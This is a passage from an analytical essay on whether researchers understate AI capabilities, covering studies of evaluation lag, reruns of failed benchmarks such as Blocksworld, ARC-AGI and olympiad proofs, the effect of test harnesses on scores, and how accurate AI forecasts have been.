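Bowman attributes underclaiming largely to an overreaction to hype. Readers of an early draft objected that academics understate earlier work in many fields, including ones without hype, for ordinary career reasons. A new method looks more impressive if the old ones look bad, and copying someone else's description of a result is easier than checking whether it is still true. This explanation fits Jang and Lukasiewicz better, because announcing a better language model would be an odd way to dampen enthusiasm for language models. Bowman accepted that his account had been a little too charitable to some authors.

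An author's motive for exaggerating a failure affects what kind of damage to expect. An author who exaggerates to offer a remedy encourages others to work on the problem. Some of them may then waste months fixing something that newer models already do well, but this is a different harm from a field abandoning a good idea.

### The growing literature on limitations

Kostikova, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLLMs*, collected nearly 250,000 papers from January 2022 to March 2025, filtered them by keyword, and had a language model rate how extensively each remaining abstract discussed the limitations of large language models. The model's ratings matched human ratings almost as closely as the human ratings matched each other. The share of papers on large language models that discussed limitations in some depth rose from about 10% in early 2022 to about a third by early 2025.

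Nearly half of the papers on large language models got a lower rating, given to abstracts that mention a limitation only briefly, for example to justify a new method. This is roughly what one would expect if researchers often describe failures in order to promote their own solutions. But the rating also covers other brief mentions, and the study did not check whether the limitations were real or the descriptions up to date.

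The growth of this literature is hard to reconcile with the idea that talk of limitations drives researchers away from language models in general. By late 2024, over 75% of the papers at the language conferences in the study were about large language models, so interest in the models and in their failures was growing at the same time. Research on particular topics may still have suffered, and the study does not cover funders. Kostikova and colleagues warn that their figures measure how much attention the limitations get, not how serious they are. More papers about failures can also be a sign of progress, because researchers have little reason to study how models misread very long documents until some models can process them.

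### Are published tests falling further behind?

In medicine, at least, the delay between a model's release and the publication of studies that name it has grown. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) examined 11,628 records published between January 2023 and June 2026. About half named a model in the title or abstract. For these, the average time from the release of the newest model named to the study's publication rose from about 4 months to 18.

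Some of this increase was unavoidable, because a model that receives no updates keeps getting older. If the mix of model families had stayed as it was in 2023, the average lag would have reached almost 33 months. The move to newer models offset an estimated 56% of the ageing that would otherwise have occurred.

The most rigorous studies used some of the oldest models. In randomized trials, which assign people or cases to different conditions by chance, the median lag was 21 months, compared with 3 months in preprints (papers released before peer review). Only half of the trials that named a model specified the exact version. The collection included only 84 randomized trials, so doctors looking for strong evidence have few to choose from, and many of those tested a product that is no longer available.

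Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute the lag to researchers' choice of models rather than to slow trials. They found that 62% of trials used a model family its developer had stopped updating, compared with 16% of preprints, and that among studies of families still in development, trials and preprints had about the same lag. But a trial can start with a current model and finish after the developer has moved on, so a trial can end up in the discontinued group because it was slow. Their measure of lag also counts later updates to a model family in a study's favor, which makes lags for families still in development short almost by definition. For example, GPT-4 came out in March 2023, but the studies that name it have a median lag of only three months. We therefore can't tell from the comparison whether faster trials would help.

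A model's age is also an imperfect guide to its ability, because companies release strong and weak models at the same time. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) therefore compared models by their scores on an index that combines many benchmarks and gives GPT-5 a score of 150. They identified 18,574 papers from 2022 to 2026 that test language models in medicine, law, education, programming, scientific reasoning and other areas. For each paper with enough information, they compared the best model it tested with the best one publicly available at the time of the test.

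The median gap was 10.45 points, about a third more than the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months apart. It grew by about four points a year. The size of the gap is uncertain because most papers don't say when the tests took place. The main estimate assumes they took place six months before publication. Assuming a full year lowers the median gap to 3.8 points, and assuming the day of publication raises it to 14.8. Among the 746 papers that gave a usable date, the median gap was 3.5 points. The typical paper was behind under every assumption, but perhaps not by much.

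### From one model to "AI"

Testing an old model is less of a problem if the paper draws conclusions only about that model. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts drew conclusions about AI or language models in general, and that the odds of an abstract doing so rose by 23% a year. In their hypothetical example, a study tests GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, without tools and concludes that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. A newspaper could then report that AI fails at diagnosis, and a doctor who read only the abstract would have no reason to doubt the report.

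The worst cases are less common. In fields where one would expect a comparison with human professionals, 8.9% of papers used a model about a generation or more behind, left out important information about the test settings, and also drew a general conclusion about AI without comparing it with people.

Gringras and Salahshoor also checked whether papers with negative conclusions used weaker models than papers with positive ones. They found no clear difference, and both kinds of paper used models that were behind the frontier. This is evidence against the suspicion that critics pick weak models to report failures.

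Research papers that present old results as facts about AI today will tend to understate what AI can do, even if the choice of models is unbiased. If an old model failed a test, a newer one may have passed it before the paper even came out, whereas AI can usually still pass a test that an old model passed.

This tendency doesn't justify assuming that a newer model has fixed any particular failure. *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing*, a study of several hospitals, found that newer models did better on average, but models from the same period varied so much that release date was a poor predictor of clinical performance. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the tests, so we can't tell from their figures how many of the negative conclusions were out of date.

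Missing details make it harder for readers to judge this for themselves. Of the papers that tested a model with a reasoning mode, only 2% stated in the abstract whether it was on, and only 21% of those with available full text stated it anywhere. That setting can make an enormous difference, as GPT-5.2's results on logic puzzles showed. *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies*, a review of 137 studies, found that only 39% gave the date when the researchers questioned the chatbot. Only one study described any attempt to test or improve the prompts, so readers of the others could not tell whether a bad answer was due to the model or the prompt.

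### Underclaiming outside computer science

Bowman's terms have since spread to other subjects. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* applies them to democratic deliberation, in which citizens discuss a public question and try to reach a common position. It treats calling language models "stochastic parrots" as a form of underclaiming that is useful as a warning but can hide what the models are good for. One example is the Habermas Machine, a language model that drafts statements for a group based on its members' opinions. In an experiment with 5,734 people in the UK, participants preferred its statements to those written by human mediators. However, their views were more likely to shift towards the majority position than towards the minority one, which supports some caution.

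The chapter cites a survey of 1,850 people in Germany, who were less willing to take part in deliberation if AI helped to run it, particularly if they were already sceptical of AI. Low expectations may therefore keep people from using a system that could help them, but the survey does not show that researchers' claims caused the scepticism. The chapter also does not estimate how many useful applications people miss because of underclaiming.

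### What researchers think their colleagues believe

Researchers may choose topics based on what they think others in their field believe, and they can be wrong about that. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), a survey that Bowman helped to write, asked language researchers for their own opinions and to guess how many of their colleagues agreed. It ran from May to June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. The main results are from 327 people, about 5% of those who had recently published at least two papers at the field's leading venues.

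Respondents misjudged each other's views most on the question of scale. Only 17% agreed that larger versions of existing techniques, with the data and computing power that could exist this century, would solve practically any important problem in the field. On average, respondents had expected 47% to agree. Someone could reject such a sweeping statement and still expect rapid progress, so the other 83% were not necessarily pessimistic about language models.

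By contrast, respondents had a good idea of how divided the field was about language understanding. When asked whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense, 51% agreed, and respondents guessed on average that 49% would. So papers that cited Bender and Koller as having settled this question were not reporting a consensus.

The sample was not very representative. Of the respondents, 58% were in the United States, compared with 35% of the members of the field's main professional association, and more than a third had heard about the survey through Twitter. People who follow arguments on Twitter may have a particularly distorted idea of what their colleagues think. But if researchers get their impression of the field from Twitter, the survey needed to measure that distortion too.

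Researchers may underclaim partly because they misjudge what their colleagues believe. Someone who thinks half the field expects scale to solve everything has more reason to emphasize failures than someone who knows that only a sixth does.

Mistaken beliefs about colleagues' views could also discourage research directly. Michael and colleagues point out that a junior researcher may avoid an important topic if they think reviewers won't value it. In the 2022 survey, half of the respondents thought that explicit representations of linguistic structure would be necessary for some important problems, and people underestimated how many of their colleagues agreed. A student who wanted to work on linguistic structure might therefore have given up the idea because they overestimated other people's enthusiasm for scale. This suggests that the topics at risk were probably not the ones that worry critics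 of pessimism. Respondents were not asked whether they had changed topic for such a reason.

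## Tests that AI systems failed and were later given again

Giving a test again is the only way to learn whether an old negative result still holds. Researchers have repeated several of the best-known tests that AI systems failed in recent years, or run similar ones. We can't estimate what share of reported failures last from famous cases alone, but we can follow each case from the first score to the latest and see whether the negative result discouraged other researchers from working on the problem.

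### Planning with toy blocks

Blocksworld is an old AI exercise involving piles of blocks on a table. A robot hand can move one block at a time, and the task is to list the actions that lead to a required arrangement. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues gave such problems to the language models GPT-3 and BLOOM. No problem had more than five blocks, and most needed at most eight actions. People solved 78% in a preliminary trial. The models did badly, and the researchers concluded that "as of right now" language models were "pretty ineffective" at reasoning about actions and change. On a later version of the group's test set, *PlanBench* (2022), GPT-4 produced a correct plan about a third of the time.

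The group gave the test again in September 2024 and reported the results in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024). LRMs are large reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The best ordinary language model, Llama 3.1 405B, now solved 62.6% of the problems, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview solved 97.8%. A disguised version of the test, Mystery Blocksworld, keeps the logic but replaces the familiar words with unrelated ones, so having read about stacking blocks doesn't help. Ordinary models still did as poorly on this version as they had when the benchmark first appeared. o1-preview solved 52.8% of the disguised problems, and 37.3% when random strings replaced the words.

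The original claim was therefore out of date for the plain problems and half right about the disguised ones. Valmeekam and Kambhampati's group still believed that "approximate retrieval" (recalling something similar from training) cannot solve planning reliably. That may be true, but it is hard to test, because one can always say that a successful model must be doing something other than retrieval. Someone who had taken "LLMs can't plan" to apply to all text-predicting networks would have been wrong about o1-preview, which is one. To its credit, the group tested o1-preview within weeks of its release and reported how well it did.

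The claim doesn't seem to have discouraged research on planning. *What's the Plan?* (2024) took the strongest view of the failures, that language models "lack essential search and world modeling capabilities", and then tried to develop better planning techniques for them. *Exploring and Benchmarking the Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2024) moved on to larger problems and put many solved examples in the prompt. It also found that Gemini 1.5 Pro did better on the original problems when the prompt ended with a request for the plan "as plain text without formatting" instead of "My plan is as follows", so part of the measured failure at planning evidently came from answers that weren't in the expected format.

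### Olympiad proofs

*Proof or Bluff?* (2025) tested reasoning models on a harder task, writing full proofs for the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Experts marked the proofs. Earlier mathematics benchmarks had mostly checked final answers, which a model can reach by bad reasoning or a lucky guess. In the first version of the paper, from March 2025, every model averaged less than 5% of the points. Gemini 2.5 Pro, added shortly afterwards, got about a quarter. The researchers wrote that the results showed "substantial limitations of current LLMs in generating rigorous proofs".

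Four months later, Google DeepMind announced that an advanced version of Gemini had officially reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, with 35 points out of 42. OpenAI reported the same score for an experimental model. The exam and the models were different, so this isn't strictly a rerun, but the international problems are no easier than the American ones. By July 2026 a model was settling research questions such as the cycle double cover conjecture.

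*Proof or Bluff?* limited its claim to "current" models, so the claim was true, but it soon became outdated. It would have misled a teacher or funder who read it in August 2025 without checking the date.

Gemini 2.5 Pro got about 32% of the points on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad when testers sampled 32 answers to each problem and had the model pick the best. Yichen Huang and Lin Yang then built a procedure in which the same model, with unchanged weights, repeatedly criticized and corrected its own proofs. They reported correct solutions to five of the six problems.

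There is no sign that the March result discouraged anyone. It can't have done much to inspire the July medals either, since DeepMind had already reached the silver-medal standard in 2024 and was clearly going to try again. But it did attract work on measurement. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) cites it and deals with how to mark proofs written in ordinary language, a job that had required human experts.

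### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which compared models with and without reasoning on puzzles whose size the researchers could increase step by step. The models included two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 and V3. On small puzzles, the models without reasoning did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, the accuracy of both fell to zero, and the paper concluded that reasoning models "ultimately encounter the same fundamental limitations" as the others.

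One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 10 disks need 1,023 moves and 15 need 32,767. The models had to write out every move.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) appeared within days. Its human author, Alex Lawsen, credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing. The comment mainly objects that long solutions exceeded the models' maximum output, and that the models sometimes wrote that they were stopping for this reason. Its other main objection is that some of the river-crossing puzzles, where pairs of people have to cross in a small boat under certain restrictions, had no solution. With a boat for three, the puzzle is impossible for six pairs or more, but the automatic scorer still counted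 these puzzles as failures. The comment also reports that models could write a short program that prints all the moves for 15 disks.

The second objection is correct, but the first is only partly correct. If a move takes about 10 tokens, then 10 disks need roughly 10,000 tokens, well within the 64,000 that the models were allowed, yet accuracy had already collapsed by about that point. Length can explain the failures from 13 disks upwards, where a solution takes at least 8,191 moves, or about 82,000 tokens. In July 2025, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran the puzzles for *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* and found partial support for both sides. The models still had trouble at around eight disks, even when they could work in short stages, but they solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs once the researchers left out the impossible cases.

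Slips that compound, as they do in long addition, would produce much of this pattern. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time has a 36% chance of finishing 10 disks without an error, and practically no chance of finishing 15. This would also explain why Shojaee and colleagues saw no improvement when they gave the models the correct procedure, since knowing the procedure doesn't prevent slips. It doesn't explain their finding that the models put less effort into reasoning as the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed.

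Checking should help if slips are the problem, and in November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues showed that it does. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, they used a small model without special reasoning training to complete the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They asked for one move at a time and sampled answers until one led the others by a fixed number of votes. Suppose, for illustration, that each sample is right 99% of the time, there is one wrong alternative, errors are independent, and the required lead is four votes. The chance of choosing the wrong move is then about 1 in 99⁴, or 1 in 96 million, and the chance of getting through the whole puzzle is about 99%.

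Defenders of the Apple paper can fairly answer that Meyerson's program did the organizing, and that the paper was about what the models do by themselves. If so, the limitation concerns models working unaided in one long attempt, which is much narrower than a "fundamental" limitation.

### Three generations of ARC

The computer scientist François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, published by ARC Prize, which runs the tests, reports that GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. OpenAI later released a different version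 of o3, which scored 53% at medium effort.

ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of the same kind, followed in March 2025. Every task in its test sets had been solved by at least two people. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that o3 had scored 3% as of May 14, and generally treats scores below 5% as noise. ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026 and consists of small video games without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. A score of 100% means completing every level with no more actions than a typical person who completed it. R&D World notes that every leading model scored below 1% at launch.

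Most of the later scores in the table come from ARC Prize's *Results*. The last column gives results from a setup adapted to the company's own models.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3.0% | – | – |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 0.5% | – |
| July 9, 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 7.8% | – |
| July 24, 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.2% | – |
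| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

(The 70.3% is ARC Prize's figure, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes it.)

The first scores were low partly because the designers were looking for tasks that existing systems fail. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version as "easy for humans, hard for AI". As with Bowman's adversarial test sets, a score near zero on such a test is weak evidence of how well the same systems reason on other tasks.

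ARC Prize also acknowledged that one of its predictions had failed. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, its staff expected AI systems to need many more actions than people, even on games the systems could finish. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports that with the adapted setup, the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

### How the setup changes the score

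A harness is the program that connects a model to a test. It determines what input the model receives, which tools it can use and how much of its earlier work it can access. Much of elicitation consists of choosing a good harness, and ARC-AGI-3 is the best-documented example of how much that choice matters.

GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 puzzled OpenAI, because the same model had finished commercial video games. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), two OpenAI employees reported that the standard harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. The employees changed both settings to match OpenAI's own products, so that the model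 kept its reasoning and summarized old material. In July 2026, Zeng, Wang and colleagues went much further in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Their harness, Schema, has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan.

| Harness for GPT-5.6 Sol | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | hidden | 7.8% |
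| Standard | public | 13.3% |
| Reasoning kept, old material summarized | public | 38.3% |
| Schema | public | 95.4% |

For comparison, OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. (People can solve all the games, but not every person solves every game, or does so efficiently.)

The last row likely overstates the improvement, because anyone can study the public games while designing a harness, and Zeng and colleagues reran the games that scored below 80 at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result. The difference between 13% and 95% is still far too large for these two factors to explain all of it. None of these changes altered the model's weights.

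The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports Chollet's view of which figure reflects the model's real ability. He considers general settings fair if they are available to every customer, but not a harness built for the benchmark, because it may contain knowledge about the test. This seems a sensible place to draw the line for comparing models, though a company deciding whether to automate a job will use a harness built for that job. The first July score mostly measured GPT-5.6 with a poor memory, and in either case a failure under one harness is weak evidence that the model can't do the task.

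Comparing scores from different harnesses also exaggerates progress. When GPT-6 Astra came out, many news reports compared its 99.9% with GPT-5.6's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two figures came from different setups, and that TNW's own launch coverage had made the same comparison. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still remarkable for two months. With the adapted harness, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to "none".

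### Did the models just learn the tests?

There is reason to be suspicious of high scores on the ARC-AGI tests. OpenAI trained o3 on ARC-AGI-1's public training tasks, which ARC Prize provides for that purpose. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) reports that entrants had run about 10,000 evaluations over four years of competitions, enough for the test's designers to suspect overfitting. It also says that o3's high score isn't comparable with earlier ones because o3 used so much more computing. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) puts the cost of that run at roughly $346,000. *ARC Prize 2025 Refinement Loops Drive AI Reasoning Progress* (2025) reports that some models tested on ARC-AGI-2 used the correct colours for ARC's number codes without being told the code, so they must have seen a good deal of ARC material in training.

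A system that passes a test with hidden tasks can't have simply memorized the answers, but it may have practised on thousands of similar puzzles. For some purposes that is a valid objection, because a person who has practised a type of puzzle for months may be no better at anything else.

A new test in a different format gives some idea of how far the practice carries over. In November 2026 Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored slightly higher on ARC-AGI-2, at 83.9%, but 72.4% on ARC-AGI-3. So a high score on ARC-AGI-2 was a poor predictor of the score on ARC-AGI-3. Differences in harness may explain some of the gap, as they did for GPT-5.6, but hardly all of it.

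Supporters of the test and critics of the industry agree that passing it does not prove general intelligence. ARC Prize said so before anyone passed, and notes that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of real life. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the result impressive but expected plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks. This is a strong objection to inferring general ability from the score. But it is no defense of the claim that AI systems can't learn the rules of an unfamiliar game, which people had inferred from the March scores.

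### Limits that have held

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell better research proposals from worse ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety experiments, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers felt confident and the scores differed by at least two points. Baig, Joren and Benton estimate that other researchers' scores favour the higher-scoring proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose it 60% of the time.

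Guessing on all 92 pairs would give an average score of 50%, with a standard deviation of about 5 points, so 60% is only just distinguishable from guessing. Models that lead on other benchmarks, such as Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored close to chance. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, which makes the scores a poor guide to which model is best.

How much this result shows again depends partly on elicitation. The human judges could talk to each other and change their minds, while a model saw two proposals and gave a probability. A commenter on *TASTE* at the online forum LessWrong doubted that either side had the resources to form a considered opinion. No one seems to have worked as hard to get good answers from models on this test as Zeng and colleagues did on ARC-AGI-3. The answer key is also based on opinion, since nobody carried out the proposals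 to see which worked. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different questions, which is one reason Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap.

Other tests mostly point the same way. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave AI agents the literature of a research area up to the end of 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals from them, and compared these with what researchers in the area published in 2026. The agents often found the right general direction but fell well short in turning it into the specific approaches people later used. An idea that nobody published in 2026 may still be good, however. GPT-6.2 Astra set a new record on *TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems with experts on judgment about experiments. Mowshowitz, who reports this, thinks the test may be more about experimental design and that the score may involve some leakage.

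A third kind of test grades finished work rather than judgments of taste. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes an experiment in which Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. The researchers who had written the papers then graded the results like conference submissions. The agents had done all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and they scored 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They misjudged what was good enough to publish and didn't abandon approaches that weren't working. A later run with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra showed nearly all the same failures. The experiment covered only two papers, and the graders had their own answers to the same questions in mind. But the agents had ample time and tools, which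 makes their failure harder to blame on the setup.

These limits were reported recently. The TASTE result was three months old in late November 2026, and *Proof or Bluff?* had been out for four months when the gold medals overturned the impression it left. Ordinary language models failed Mystery Blocksworld for over two years before a new kind of model solved half of it.

### A limit as a research target

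None of these failures seems to have driven researchers out of a field, and the ARC tests are the clearest case of a failure that drew them in. One of ARC Prize's stated aims is to increase "the number of AI researchers exploring new ideas". It offered $700,000 in the ARC-AGI-2 track of its 2026 competition alone, with a target score of 85%, and entrants must publish their code to be eligible for a prize. In 2024, 1,430 teams competed on ARC-AGI-1, and the top score was 53.5%. The following year ARC Prize switched to ARC-AGI-2, on which the best models then scored about 3%. ARC Prize still counted 1,455 teams that year, and the number of papers submitted rose from 47 to 90, which suggests that low scores did not put people off.

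The winning score that year was 24%. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85% in December 2026, and the best reached 91.25%. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard with an open model, four modest graphics processors and no internet access. Several agents write and test small programs for each puzzle, and another agent revises their answers. Frieder attributes the result to many separate improvements, including methods for fitting a large model onto small hardware, which could be useful well beyond puzzles.

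Denrell's bias reverses in this situation, because a bad result leads people to try more often. Trying was attractive because each attempt took few resources and was scored quickly, nobody could dispute a success, and there was money for it. The designers also presented the failure as something AI hadn't managed yet. Minsky and Papert, by contrast, told their readers that extending perceptrons to many layers was probably sterile, and they offered no prize for disproving this.

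A test can attract further research without offering prize money. TASTE has no prize, but by October 2026 *rTaste* (2026), *TasteVal* and *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (2026) had all cited it in work on measuring or training research taste. The topic was already popular, so some of this work would have happened without TASTE.

Competition entry lists show who took part, but not who heard that language models can't reason and chose another subject. We also don't know what the 1,455 teams would otherwise have worked on. A prize draws effort towards whatever the test measures, and if that is a poor guide to the ability people care about, some of the effort goes into doing well on the test rather than improving that ability. The cases are strong evidence against the idea that reports of failure are discouraging in themselves. But they don't show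 what happens when a report comes without a test that anyone can retake, or when the person who believes it controls the budget.

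## How accurate surveys and forecasting tournaments have been

Surveys and forecasting tournaments are a better guide than famous cases to how often people misjudge AI, because many people answer the same questions in advance. Since 2022, most participating groups have underestimated how fast AI would improve. Their forecasts were least accurate for mathematics and much more accurate for some benchmarks one year ahead and for the economy as a whole.

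### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. The 169 participants were specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear weapons, and superforecasters, people who had forecast accurately in earlier tournaments. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what AI systems went on to achieve.

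| Result that AI systems reached | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If these four results had been independent, the chance of all four occurring would have been 0.2% based on the experts' forecasts and 0.003% based on the superforecasters'. But they were not independent, because one better language model can raise all four scores. The chance of all four could still be no higher than that of the least likely one, which was 8.6% for the experts and 2.3% for the superforecasters. The experts may have been somewhat unlucky, but bad luck is a less plausible explanation for the superforecasters'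 errors.

Neither group was pessimistic about technology in general. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $4.50 per kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The superforecasters also expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the experts expected 0.60 million, but machines removed 0.01 million.

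Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. However, neither individual forecasters nor the median of everyone's forecasts beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Superforecasters mostly earned their reputation on geopolitical questions, where expecting little change is usually right, and that habit may have made their AI forecasts less accurate.

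### Forecasts for a single year

AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, surveyed 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports much discussion at the time about whether AI progress was stalling. Respondents came mainly through X and the site's newsletter. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The research group Epoch AI compared the respondents' median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the outcomes.

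| Measure | At the start | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics with checkable answers) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks, where 1 is a human expert's result) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
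| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The near-perfect forecast on FrontierMath was partly luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best score jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median afterwards was about 10% above it, so the errors nearly cancelled out.

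Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the true value. The true value fell within 87% of these ranges on SWE-bench Verified, but only 58% on revenue. Across all seven questions, the share was about 77%, which is good calibration for people who mostly had five years' experience or less in AI.

The revenue forecasts were the least accurate. The survey's starting figure was already out of date, since the companies' revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion, whereas revenue grew almost fivefold.

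Some forecasts were too high. Some people reasonably expected SWE-bench Verified scores to soar because AI companies work hard on that test, but they were wrong. Others also overestimated how much the public would worry about AI, expecting job losses and safety fears to make it a leading concern. Respondents who expected machines to surpass people by 2030 were no more accurate on the benchmarks than those who expected it later. In the 2022 tournament, there was similarly no consistent link between short-term accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks, so we can't use a good one-year record to decide whose forecasts for the 2030s to trust.

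### What a panel of experts expected

The Forecasting Research Institute began a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

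The median expert expected AI systems to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, while the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts expected a score of 90% or more by then. The best score had reached 94% by September 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, had forecast 32% for the end of 2026, more than most panelists did. The typical panelist therefore expected a lower score for the end of 2026 than AI Digest's respondents had expected for the end of 2025, although the panelists answered later and had more evidence.

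A forecast about programming was exceeded even sooner. In the survey of November and December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. However, a reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had solved one each, but together they had solved three different problems, or 20% of the set. The jump in the best single score therefore made progress look larger than it was, though even 20% would have been above the forecast for 2026.

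LEAP also asked about time horizons, a measure developed by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on a range of software tasks, then fits a curve that relates a model's success rate to how long each task takes a person. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours is

1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time, and b measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and b is 1, for example, the chance of success on a three-hour task is 1 / (1 + 1/4), or 80%, so the model's 80% time horizon is three hours. Task lengths are measured by how long the task would take a person, and the model may finish much sooner.

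When LEAP asked about this in April and May 2026, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* notes that METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May, before the survey had closed. The experts' and superforecasters' forecasts could still prove right, but they left room for less than half an hour of improvement over the next seven months. Todd had predicted six hours for the end of 2026 and in October considered that forecast on track.

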